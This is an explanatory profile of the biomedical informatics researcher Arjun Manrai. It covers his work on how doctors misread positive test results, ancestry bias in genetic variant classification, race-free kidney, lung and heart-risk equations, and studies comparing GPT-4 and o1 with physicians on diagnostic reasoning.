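# Arjun (Raj) Manrai: his career, research and views on testing medical AI

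## Training and early work on how doctors read test results (to 2015)

Arjun "Raj" Manrai is an assistant professor of biomedical informatics (the use of computing and statistics to study medical data) at Harvard Medical School. He is also Senior Deputy Editor of NEJM AI, a journal of medical artificial intelligence from the publishers of the New England Journal of Medicine. Since 2023 he has been known mainly for studies comparing physicians with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. His department profile, Harvard Medical School's *Arjun Manrai*, lists both titles. The school's later page *AI and the Future of Medicine*, which covers his April 2026 study in *Science*, still lists him as an assistant professor.

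Manrai came to medicine from physics and is not a physician. He earned his bachelor's degree at Harvard College in 2008, with highest honours according to Boston Children's Hospital's page *Arjun Raj Manrai*. The publication list on that page begins in 2007 with a method for analysing microarrays (chips that read many stretches of genetic material at once), followed by work on the geometry of protein phosphorylation and the genes behind one form of prostate cancer. The first publication listed there on diagnostic tests is a one-page piece he published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, about a urine test for kidney-transplant rejection.

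By then he was a doctoral student in bioinformatics and integrative genomics at the Harvard-MIT Division of Health Sciences and Technology. Isaac Kohane advised his thesis, *Statistical foundations for precision medicine* (2015), and has continued to work with him since. Kohane was the founding chair of Harvard's Department of Biomedical Informatics and, according to Harvard Medical School's *HMS Biomedical Informatics Pioneer Named Editor-in-Chief of New AI Journal*, the first editor of NEJM AI. Manrai went on to work in that department and then on the journal. The two also co-wrote *Methods to Enhance the Reproducibility of Precision Medicine* (Manrai, Patel and colleagues, 2016), which already lists Manrai in Kohane's department, and a 2024 article on medical AI and human values.

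In May 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began funding Manrai at Boston Children's Hospital through a five-year career development award, which pays for supervised research on the way to an independent post. According to NIH's *Precision Cardiovascular Medicine for Multi-Ethnic Populations*, his mentors were Kohane, Joseph Loscalzo and John Ioannidis, and the plan included courses in echocardiography and time in cardiology clinics, useful training for a physicist who meant to study heart disease. He also holds a faculty position in the hospital's Computational Health Informatics Program. By December 2022, when he introduced himself on the podcast *NEJM AI Grand Rounds*, he was an assistant professor at Harvard Medical School.

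### What a positive result means

Manrai's early research turns on one piece of arithmetic, and it is worth doing slowly. Two numbers describe how well a diagnostic test works. Its sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive. Its false positive rate is the proportion of people without the disease who test positive anyway. (Doctors often quote specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.)

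A patient with a positive result wants to know something else: the positive predictive value, or the probability that a person who tests positive has the disease. Nobody can work this out from the first two numbers alone. It also depends on prevalence, the proportion of people in the tested group who have the disease. Bayes' rule combines the three, here in the form that *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* applies to mammograms:

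$$PPV=\frac{\text{prevalence}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{prevalence}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{prevalence})\times\text{false positive rate}}$$

The top of the fraction counts the ill people who test positive. The bottom counts everyone who tests positive, ill or healthy.

If a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it misses no cases but has a false positive rate of 5%, then testing 1,000 people would produce about 51 positive results. One would come from the person who is ill, and about 50 would come from the 999 who are healthy. About 1 in 51 positive results, or just under 2%, would therefore be correct.

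Most people find this answer far too low. The test seems good, and it is good; healthy people simply outnumber the ill by so much that a small error rate among them swamps the one true case. Keep the test exactly as it is and change only the group that takes it, and the answer moves a long way:

| Prevalence in the tested group | Ill people who test positive, per 1,000 tested | Healthy people who test positive, per 1,000 tested | Positive predictive value |
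|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | about 50 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 25 | 95% |

Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* describes a blood test from 2014 that predicted Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment with over 90% accuracy. In a population where 1% have the condition, about 92% of the test's positive results would be wrong. Among people over 60, where prevalence is nearer 5%, roughly two-thirds would be wrong. The pharmacologist David Colquhoun, who calculated these figures, complained that neither the scientific paper nor the press coverage had mentioned any of this.

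### The 2014 survey

Manrai and his collaborators tested whether doctors know this in "Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math", a research letter that JAMA Internal Medicine published in April 2014. They asked 61 doctors, other hospital staff and medical students at one Boston hospital for the positive predictive value in the case above, where the prevalence is 1 in 1,000 and the false positive rate is 5%. They took the question word for word from a survey that Casscells and colleagues published in 1978, and made clear that it concerned screening, where the doctor knows nothing about the person's symptoms.

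Fourteen of the 61 (23%) gave the right answer. Science News reported that six of 25 attending physicians (the senior doctors) and two of ten medical students got it right, which leaves six of the other 26. The most common answer was 95%.

If 5% of healthy people test positive, the other 95% test negative. Respondents who answered 95% had apparently mistaken the probability of a negative result in a healthy person for the probability of disease given a positive result, which the question asked for. Clinicians make a similar mistake when a question does state the sensitivity. According to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found that clinicians often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, and that only about 10% reach the correct answer when the information is given as conditional probabilities.

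Strictly, the question can't be answered as posed because it leaves out the test's sensitivity. The 2% figure assumes that the test catches every case, which makes it the highest possible answer. If the test caught only half the cases, its positive predictive value would be about 1%. A respondent who noticed the omission should therefore have given an answer even further from 95%.

People explaining the answer can make mistakes too. A reader writing to The BMJ objected to an explanation that counted 50 positive results and concluded that the chance was 1 in 50. The explanation had left the one true positive out of the total. The error is harmless here because 1 in 50 and 1 in 51 are nearly the same. But with a disease that affects 1 person in 10, the same shortcut would divide 100 ill people by 50 positive results and give a probability of 200%.

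The 61 respondents were a convenience sample from one hospital, meaning people whom the researchers could easily reach. If they had been a random draw from all doctors and students, 14 correct answers would put the true share who could answer correctly between about 14% and 35%. Even the top of that range is well below half, so chance is unlikely to explain the main finding. The data can't show whether experience helps, because two correct answers from ten students would fit a true rate anywhere from 6% to 51%. These ranges also don't measure how far this hospital resembles others. The letter's conclusion was only that most respondents "in this single-hospital study" could not do the calculation. *Illusion of knowledge* cites eight further studies, including the 1978 survey, in which clinicians had trouble with the same task.

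A harder problem is that the puzzle may not resemble anything doctors do. A doctor starts from a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, and usually orders a test because something on that list already looks likely, so her patients belong in the lower rows of the table above. For a patient who is as likely as not to have the disease, 95% is the right answer. Perhaps some respondents answered the screening question as if they already suspected the disease, which gives a badly wrong answer. The survey cannot distinguish that explanation from an inability to do the calculation, and it involved no observation of anyone treating a patient.

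Better evidence on this came later, from other researchers. *Accuracy of practitioner estimates of probability of diagnosis* (2021) surveyed 553 practitioners, most of them resident or attending physicians, about ordinary clinical scenarios. They overestimated the probability of disease before any test in every scenario, and they overestimated it again afterwards. For pneumonia after a positive radiology result their estimate was 95%, while the published evidence supported 46% to 65%. Manrai wrote the invited commentary. As the limbic reported, he cautioned that such scenarios simplify real cases, in which examination findings and patient demographics may play a role, and he asked what tacit assumptions the respondents had folded into their answers. (He returned to the subject in 2023, in a study that compared clinicians' estimates with an AI model's.)

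The 2021 results also fit poorly with his earlier comments in WGBH's *Doctors' muddled statistical knowledge may harm patients* (2015). He granted there that many doctors intuitively understand the tests they order often, and said the danger lay in new and unfamiliar ones. But doctors overrated imaging for pneumonia, which is a very familiar test.

His point about the new tests was better supported. The WGBH article was about prenatal screening tests, which companies were then selling to pregnant women with advertised accuracy above 99%. Some studies had found that, for many of the conditions involved, a positive result was less than 50% likely to be correct. An investigation by the New England Center for Investigative Reporting found that some women had ended pregnancies after false positives, relying on the advertised figures and poor advice from their doctors. Taking the advertised 99%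 as the chance that a positive result is correct is the same mistake as in the survey question, where the figure was 95%.

### Proposals for training

Manrai and his co-authors wanted premedical requirements to include statistics rather than calculus, "which is seldom used in clinical practice". The Incidental Economist's *You can read JAMA, or watch Healthcare Triage…* also quotes their practical proposals. They said doctors need accurate figures for the sensitivity and specificity of the tests they order. They also suggested that software inside the electronic ordering system could prevent common errors, and that a smartphone could do the calculation at the point of care.

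The survey gives a reason to want a remedy, but it tested none of these, and by residency doctors may have forgotten a statistics course they took at 19. The software looks more promising because it doesn't rely on a doctor's memory. But it would still need a starting probability, and the 2021 survey found that doctors get this wrong too. A doctor who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but believes that a 1-in-1,000 disease affects 1 person in 100 will calculate a 17% chance that a patient who tests positive has it, when the true chance is 2%.

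People also reason better with natural frequencies, which are plain counts of people, than with percentages, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995. Suppose 1% of a group of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 9%. It is tedious to work out from these percentages how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer, but counts give the answer without a formula. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, or about 9%.

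### The doctoral thesis

In his thesis, completed the year after the survey, Manrai applied the same arithmetic to researchers rather than doctors. He introduced a measure he called the "dataset positive predictive value", which describes how reproducible findings are when many research teams separately mine one shared dataset.

Searching for associations closely resembles screening patients. Each association that a team tests, say between a chemical in the blood and a disease, is like a patient who may or may not be ill. The statistical test is like the diagnostic test, and the conventional 5% threshold for significance is its false positive rate. The prevalence is the share of tested associations that are real. If that share is 1 in 100 and the teams detect 80% of the real ones, then by the ordinary form of Bayes' rule only about 14% of their positive findings would be true.

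Sharing data makes it harder to know how many associations have been tested, because teams that share a database work at different times and each sees mainly its own results. If twenty teams each test a different false association at the 5% threshold, on average one will get a positive result, and that team may not know that the other nineteen found nothing. A genomic test also checks a very large number of possibilities, but it does so at once, and the laboratory knows how many.

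The rest of the thesis dealt with patients. Its main example was hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited heart disease for which doctors use DNA sequencing to judge the risk to a patient's relatives. Manrai found that mistakes in classifying genetic variants could disproportionately affect African Americans.

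## Genetic misdiagnosis and race in clinical equations (2016 to 2024)

The last part of Manrai's thesis grew into a paper in the New England Journal of Medicine. Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, showed that a laboratory had told patients that harmless variants were causing their heart disease. The error went back to the people whom earlier researchers had used for comparison. Over the next eight years Manrai asked which people lay behind other medical standards, including the equations doctors use for the kidneys, lungs and heart. (His 2026 study of language models in *Science* has no subgroup analysis.)

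Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is an unexplained thickening of the heart muscle that affects about 1 person in 500. It is best known for killing young athletes, though some patients never have symptoms. In more than a third of patients, sequencing finds a pathogenic variant, meaning a change in DNA classified as causing disease. Doctors can then test the patient's relatives for the same variant.

If the variant is harmless, relatives who carry it go through years of heart checks and may give up sport for nothing. Relatives who don't carry it are falsely reassured that they are safe, which is arguably worse. They stop having checks, although nobody has found what caused the disease in their family.

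### How a harmless variant comes to look harmful

Researchers looking for the cause of the disease usually began by sequencing a handful of genes in their patients. When they found an unfamiliar variant, they checked for it in controls, people without the disease. If no control had it, they assumed it was rare in the general population, which made it seem a likely cause of a rare disease.

This reasoning works only if the controls would have included some carriers had the variant been harmless. Suppose a share $f$ of a population carries it. The chance that a random sample of $n$ people from that population contains no carrier is

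$$P(\text{no carrier})=(1-f)^n$$

If 2% of a population carries a harmless variant, a sample of 100 people will include no carriers about 13% of the time, and a sample of 200 about 2% of the time. Recruiting more controls from that population therefore quickly reduces the chance of missing the variant. But if the variant is common only in a population the researchers left out, almost nobody they sample will carry it, and they may never find it however many people they recruit.

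One variant in the 2016 paper, MYBPC3 G278E, came from a study with 100 controls and patients in France, most of European origin but some with African ancestry. The variant is found in 1.57% of copies of the gene among Black Americans and about 0.01% among white Americans. Since each person has two copies, the variant would be absent from a group of 100 controls about 4% of the time if they were all Black Americans, and about 98% of the time if they were all white Americans.

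Manrai and his co-authors used these frequencies to simulate more diverse control groups. With 200 controls, including only 20 Black Americans, researchers would have had a 50% chance of ruling out the variant as a cause of the disease. By the same calculation, an all-white group of 200 would have given them about a 5% chance. The simulation slightly overstates these chances because it counts a variant as ruled out once a single control carries it. People can have this disease without symptoms, so a cautious researcher might wonder whether that one control had it.

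### The variants and the patients

Researchers had searched a public collection of Americans' DNA data for variants that an expert-curated database listed as causing hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, and had found 94, far more than expected for such a rare disease. Manrai and colleagues went back to the collection, which covered 4,300 white and 2,203 Black Americans, and found that five common variants accounted for about three-quarters of the excess. Between 2.9% and 27.1% of Black Americans carried each of these variants, compared with 0.02% to 2.9% of white Americans. The other 89 variants together were about equally common in both groups.

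The most common of the five variants can't be a major cause of the disease. About 27% of Black Americans carry it, but only about 0.2% of people have the disease. Even if every Black American with the disease carried the variant, fewer than 1 in 100 carriers would be ill.

The team then reviewed the records of a genetic-testing laboratory in Boston. Between 2005 and 2007, seven patients had received reports that called one of two such variants "pathogenic" or "presumed pathogenic". Five were of African ancestry, and the records gave no ancestry for the other two. In five of the seven reports, the harmless variant was the most serious finding. Six more patients had received reports that classified one of the two variants less definitely, for example as having unknown significance. The laboratory later reclassified both variants as benign.

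Seven cases at one laboratory show that the mistake affected real patients, but they are weak evidence of how often it happened, since only 8% of the laboratory's patients were Black. Nine of the 13 patients already had a clinical diagnosis of the disease, so much of the harm would have fallen on their relatives. The records did not show whether anyone had contacted the families again.

Guidelines already called for researchers to match controls to patients by ancestry. The French case shows how matching can fail when a mostly European patient group includes a few people of other backgrounds. Manrai and his co-authors therefore proposed checking every suspect variant against people of many ancestries, because a variant common in any population is unlikely to be a strong cause of a rare disease. They also wanted laboratories to calculate relative risks explicitly. In 2016 the curated database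 still put four of the five variants in its most harmful category. Such databases have since become more reliable, according to *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*.

### Who counts as normal

Routine blood tests depend on a comparison group too. A laboratory calls a result abnormal when it falls outside the range found in healthy people, so somebody has to decide who is healthy. In a 2018 JAMA essay, *In the Era of Precision Medicine and Big Data, Who Is Normal?*, Manrai, Chirag Patel and John Ioannidis tried three reasonable definitions of healthy people: those with no common disease, those who rated their own health as excellent, and those aged 18 to 40. They used data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which examines a representative sample of Americans. Depending on the definition, 12%, 16% or 27% of people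 had an abnormal result for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, by the standards of at least one demographic group. Only 5% of the sample met all three definitions.

The 2016 paper shows the danger of leaving a group out, but the essay cautions against setting a separate range for every group, because doing so can create differences that don't exist. Five racial groups, ten age bands, two genders and three income levels make 300 groups. The essay describes a simulation that drew 120 people for each group, the number that laboratory guidelines recommend, from a population with no real differences between groups. Statistically significant differences almost always appeared anyway. Some hospital laboratories reportedly use only 20 people.

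### Kidney function

For decades, doctors had used a separate standard of this kind for kidney function. Laboratories use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, along with age and sex, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The older equations also included race. They gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a non-Black patient with the same blood result, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same diagnosis.

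James Diao, then a student at Harvard Medical School, worked with Manrai on what would happen if doctors dropped the race term from equations that estimate kidney function. He later led the lung and heart studies. Their first kidney study, *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function* (2021), covered 9,522 Black adults. According to the NHS's summary, removing race could raise the prevalence of chronic kidney disease among them from 14.9% to 18.4% and move 29.1% of those who already had the disease to a more severe stage. In Harvard Medical School's *Study forecasts advantages, disadvantages for Black patients*, Manrai called removing race an important goal but warned that it might harm the people it was meant to protect.

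In 2021 a task force recommended new equations, which researchers had fitted without race. This changed the estimates for everyone. Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* gives the projections for the version that uses creatinine:

- About 434,000 Black adults would gain a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, and 584,000 would move to a more advanced stage.
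- About 5.5 million non-Black adults would lose the diagnosis, and 4.6 million would move to a less advanced stage.

For a Black patient, a lower estimate can bring earlier specialist care and evaluation for a transplant. But doctors also use the estimate to set drug doses, and about 222,000 Black adults might need smaller doses of some medicines, including drugs for diabetes and heart disease, or have to avoid them. Diao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the racial and ethnic mix of the people measured to develop an equation substantially affects how much care would change, so the choice of whom to measure still matters when the formula leaves out race.

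### Lung function

In May 2024 Diao, Manrai and their collaborators published a similar analysis of lung tests in the New England Journal of Medicine. A patient blows into a spirometer, and the doctor compares the volume of air with the volume expected from a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height. Equations from 2012 also used race, and gave lower expected volumes for Black and Asian patients. Race-neutral equations from 2022 in effect use a weighted average across groups.

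The change can be large for one person. A 72-year-old Black woman on the 2020 waiting list for lung transplants could blow out 1.96 litres. The race-based equations put that at 75% of the expected amount, and the race-neutral ones at 65%. She would have moved up 150 places on the list, with an expected wait about four and a half weeks shorter. (The US system has since stopped using spirometry to rank candidates.)

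The researchers used data on 369,077 people from NHANES, UK Biobank, a US heart study and the US transplant registry. They projected that the new equations could change whether, or how, 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. They could also change medical impairment ratings for 8.16 million. Because many rules use fixed cutoffs, the same shift affects jobs and money:

| Projected effect of race-neutral equations | Black Americans | White Americans |
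|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe impairment rating for work | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Lung function too low for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

A Black veteran could gain a larger disability payment but lose the chance to become a firefighter because of the same lung-function reading. Other researchers found in 2023 that surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from Black patients. That could likewise spare some patients dangerous complications but deny others an operation that might have cured them.

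Both sets of equations predicted symptoms, hospital stays and deaths about equally well, so accuracy did not settle which to use. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a random person who had the outcome scored lower than a random person who did not, and the two sets never differed by more than about one percentage point. At the usual cutoff, though, the race-neutral equations correctly flagged more Black people who were ill and wrongly flagged more who were not. Among White people, they flagged fewer of both.

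The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) questioned the study's estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* (2024), and the payment figures do look too high. The study's $1.10 billion increase is a 17.1% rise, which implies that Black veterans already receive about $6.4 billion a year for lung impairment, and its $0.52 billion decrease is a 1.15% cut, which implies about $45 billion for White veterans. Together, these payments would be roughly half of all VA disability compensation, yet respiratory conditions make up less than 5% of veterans' service-connected disabilities. The likely reason is that the researchers applied the VA's lung criteria to everyone in the survey who had served, whether or not the VA pays them for lung disease. This doesn't affect the direction of the change for either group.

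Some specialists defend race-specific equations. In a 2022 exchange about a different study, Miller and colleagues argued that death from any cause is not a valid outcome for judging these equations. *Reply by McCormack et al. to Townsend and Cowl* (2022) answered that treating Black Americans' lower lung function as normal may hide harm to their health. Miller and colleagues' objection applies to only part of the 2024 study, which also examined symptoms and hospital stays.

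Diao, Manrai and their co-authors left open whether the newly flagged Black patients were really ill. Some later evidence suggests they were. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, a study at one medical centre, followed Black patients whom only the new equations classed as abnormal. Their lung function changed over time much like that of Black patients whom both sets classed as abnormal.

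### Heart risk and the treatment threshold

US guidelines from 2018 and 2019 recommended cholesterol-lowering statins for most people aged 40 to 75 whose risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years was at least 7.5%. Doctors calculated this risk with equations from 2013. In 2023 the American Heart Association released replacement equations called PREVENT, which leave out race, add kidney function and usually give a much lower risk estimate.

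In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT* (2024), Diao, Shi and colleagues applied the old equations and PREVENT to 7,765 NHANES participants aged 30 to 79. PREVENT moved 53% of adults to a lower risk category and 0.41% to a higher one. If treatment thresholds stayed the same, 14.3 million fewer Americans would take or be recommended statins, and 2.62 million fewer would take or be recommended blood pressure drugs. In total, 15.8 million people would lose eligibility for at least one of the two. The typical person who lost eligibility for statins had a risk of 10.4% under the old equations and 5.3% under PREVENT.

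The study projected 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years, mostly because fewer people would take statins. Only about 40% of people with a recommendation for preventive statins take them, so if 14.3 million people lost that recommendation, about 5.8 million fewer would take the drugs. Statins would have cut their 5.3% risk by about a quarter, which across 5.8 million people is about 77,000 heart attacks and strokes. Statins also slightly raise the risk of diabetes, so the study projected nearly 58,000 fewer cases. For every 1,000 people who went without a statin, there would be about 13 more heart attacks or strokes and 10 fewer cases of diabetes.

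Black adults would lose eligibility for statins more often than White adults (9.9% compared with 8.0%), yet the study projected similar rates of additional heart attacks and strokes in both groups. In Harvard Medical School's *What Will the New Cardiovascular Risk Calculator Mean for Patients?*, Diao suggested that fewer Black Americans get these drugs now, so fewer would lose their benefit, which would partly explain the similar rates.

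Other data support the fall in eligibility. The Hospitalist reported that a separate team estimated 17.3 million people would lose a statin recommendation. A researcher on that team said patients at the highest risk would still qualify. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* found that PREVENT cut eligibility by 78.2% among 36,430 Vanderbilt clinic patients who were not on statins, compared with about 74% in the NHANES data.

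The 107,000 figure is more open to dispute. *A Critical Appraisal of Lipid Management in the Post-Statin Era* criticised it for assuming that nobody would change the treatment thresholds. Diao and Manrai had been open about that assumption, and Manrai said he was concerned that doctors would update the risk estimate without reconsidering when to treat.

The old equations overestimated risk by 40% to 80%, according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*. A calculated risk of 7.5% therefore meant a real risk of roughly 4% to 5%. HCPLive's *11 million American Adults Eligible for Statin Therapy for ASCVD* (2025) reported that a 4% threshold under PREVENT closely matches the old 7.5%. The 2024 study cites analyses in which statins bring a net benefit below 7.5%, and even below 5%, which favours lowering the threshold. If 7.5% was the right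 threshold all along, however, doctors were treating millions of people too early, and PREVENT would correct that. New US cholesterol guidelines replaced the 2018 ones in 2026, so the 107,000 figure is best read as a warning about combining the new equations with the old thresholds.

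## Comparing language models with physicians (2023 to 2026)

Nine years after the survey of Boston doctors, Manrai helped put the same kind of question to a language model. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the five cases from Morgan and colleagues' 2021 survey of 553 practitioners. Manrai went on to work regularly with Adam Rodman, an internist and medical educator at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Thomas Buckley, who was then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and later became a doctoral student in Manrai's lab at Harvard.

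GPT-4 can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the researchers ran each case 100 times. These were the median estimates after a positive test:

| Case | Reference answer | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46% to 65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3% to 9% | 8% | 50% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 2% to 11% | 69% | 70% |
| Bacteria in the urine without symptoms | 0% to 8% | 90% | 80% |
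| Hypothetical disease | 2% | 2% | 95% |

The hypothetical case has the same correct answer as the 2014 puzzle, and clinicians gave the same wrong answer to both. GPT-4 calculated it correctly. But when the question described a patient, GPT-4 overestimated the probability of pneumonia and heart disease about as badly as the clinicians did. It did worse than they did on the urine case, which the question presented as a urinary tract infection. Some clinicians noticed that it wasn't one, but GPT-4 apparently accepted the label.

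GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians in every case, both for estimates before a test and for those after a negative result. Part of that lead came from GPT-4's more consistent answers. In the urine case, the right answer before testing was at most 1%, and the clinicians' median of 20% was closer to it than GPT-4's 26%. But the clinicians' answers were so scattered that their average error was larger (32 points compared with 26). Average error seems a fair measure, since a patient gets one doctor's estimate rather than the median of all 553.

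### The cases behind the tests

Those five cases were deliberately simple because each needed a clear reference answer. The group then turned to harder, real cases from the clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) at Massachusetts General Hospital. At each conference, the patient's doctors present the history and early test results. An expert who usually had no part in the case then reasons aloud towards a differential diagnosis before the doctors reveal the answer. The pathologist Richard Cabot made the format part of Harvard's medical teaching in 1900, and what is now the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) has published the cases since 1923.

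In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed in *Science* that diagnostic computers be tested on difficult cases. Researchers have since tested each generation of diagnostic programs on CPCs, because each case has a known answer and an expert's written argument to compare with the program's, and new cases keep appearing.

They are also teaching cases, chosen because they are instructive and written so that a good enough reader could solve them. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Manrai's lab, warns that careless use of CPCs can overstate how well AI would diagnose real patients.

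Physicians often grade answers with the Bond score, which runs from 0 to 5. A list of possible diagnoses scores 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis, 4 if it contains something very close, and 0 if nothing on it comes close. Researchers usually count 4 and 5 together as a success. Wrong guesses elsewhere on the list do not lower the score.

### The *Science* study

Manrai's best-known paper appeared in *Science* on 30 April 2026, with Manrai, Rodman and Jonathan Chen of Stanford as joint senior authors. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, ran six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series, the company's first models to work through a problem in steps before answering. Five used written cases and an early version called o1-preview:

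| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose CPCs | 143 | Right diagnosis on its list in 78% | Lower, on a subset of 101 cases |
| Write out the reasoning for teaching cases | 20, in four stages | Perfect score on 78 of 80 | Attendings 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| Manage a patient's care | 5 | Median 89% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 |
| Diagnose unpublished "landmark" cases | 6 | Median 97% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 |
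| Estimate probabilities | 5 | Slightly better than GPT-4 | Far more scattered |

o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis first in 52% of the CPCs. On 70 cases that GPT-4 had also attempted, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 89%, compared with 73% for GPT-4. In the cases where it made sense to ask which test to do next, o1-preview chose correctly 87.5% of the time.

Published cases may have been in the model's training data, so the researchers compared its results on cases published before and after that data ended. It scored 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is limited reassurance, because the percentages imply that only 34 of the 143 cases were new, and a comparison with so few could miss a true drop of 20 points. The landmark cases are less likely to have been in the training data, because they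 have never been released publicly.

The most striking result is the lead of more than 40 points over every comparison group on the management cases. The five cases came from Goh and colleagues' *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a randomised trial of 92 physicians. They consisted of open questions about what to do next, with scoring guides written by experts. Even with so few cases, a lead that large is hard to attribute to chance.

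Two other results were much weaker. On the landmark cases, o1-preview scored an estimated 20 points higher than physicians without AI, but with only six answers from the model, the difference just missed significance (p=0.055). The teaching cases measured how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses it listed, meaning the dangerous conditions a doctor has to consider at once. This may be the most important measure for a tool meant to make care safer. o1-preview listed a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, attendings or residents.

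The abstract refers to a baseline of hundreds of physicians. Most of that baseline comes from the probability survey, whose 553 respondents included 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Their answers, like all the human answers in these five experiments, came from earlier studies. The graders therefore had only the model's new answers to mark, and almost certainly knew that a model had written them.

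### Seventy-six emergency patients

The sixth experiment fixed the blinding problem and used hospital records instead of tidy written cases. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in more detail. The researchers randomly selected patients who had come to Beth Israel Deaconess's emergency department during a two-week period and been admitted to the hospital. For each patient, they copied the text in the record at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), when an emergency doctor assessed the patient, and when the patient was admitted to a ward or intensive care.

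The full o1 model, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians each produced a differential diagnosis from the same text. Software reduced every answer to a plain list of at most five diseases, with abbreviations spelled out, so that style would not reveal the source. Two other attendings, who had established each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, then gave the lists Bond scores. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one scorer answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

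| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Among the 76 patients, o1's lead at triage was nine patients over one physician and 13 over the other. By admission, its lead over the first physician had shrunk to two patients, and the researchers found significant differences only at the first two stages. Both physicians were internists, who don't normally work at triage. Still, the result counters an old suspicion in the field that models do well only because someone has cleaned up the case information.

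Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the patients, who had a blood clot in the lungs and got worse after first improving. The medical team suspected the medication was failing. The model picked out the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, and that turned out to be the explanation.

The preprint had 79 patients and slightly lower scores for everyone. It described "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", although it reported the same two non-significant results. The journal version dropped "superhuman" from the title and listed both results among its limitations. Its abstract still states that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments, which is true only if one counts leads that could be due to chance.

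The o1 model was already old when the paper appeared. Brodeur and colleagues note that o3 had replaced it, and Manrai's lab has since used GPT-5.4. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, and probably underestimate it.

### Objections to the study

Most of the outside experts who commented objected to what readers might conclude from the experiments, and few faulted the experiments themselves. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the press release's claim that the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The model and the physicians in the study gave second opinions on paper and made no emergency decisions. Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort on other questions, such as who needs treatment first and who can go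 home.

Brodeur and colleagues make the same point, and call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. They also stress that the model and the physicians saw only text. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, and look at the X-ray as well as the report on it. According to Michigan Public, Rodman thinks the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

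Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the researchers did not analyse which patients the model got wrong. Its errors could have fallen mostly on elderly patients or people who speak little English, and the 67% average would not show it. The model's 25 misses at triage may have been too few to reveal a pattern, but the gap is odd in the work of Manrai, who spent eight years showing how medical standards can fail particular groups. A model that misses fewer diagnoses overall could also still miss more of the deadly ones, and Ignacio Miranda, a breast-imaging specialist, complained in Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis* that the study did not look closely at critical errors.

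Xing also pointed to the management cases, in which doctors using GPT-4 scored 41%, GPT-4 alone 42%, and doctors without it 34%. He suggested that the doctors using GPT-4 may have been deferring to it without realising. Those scores fit his explanation, but the landmark cases suggest otherwise. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on them, while doctors using it scored 76% and doctors without it 74%. If the doctors using GPT-4 had deferred to it, they would have scored far higher. Doctors with GPT-4 did not outscore GPT-4 alone in either experiment, which counts against the common claim that a doctor and an AI together will outperform either alone.

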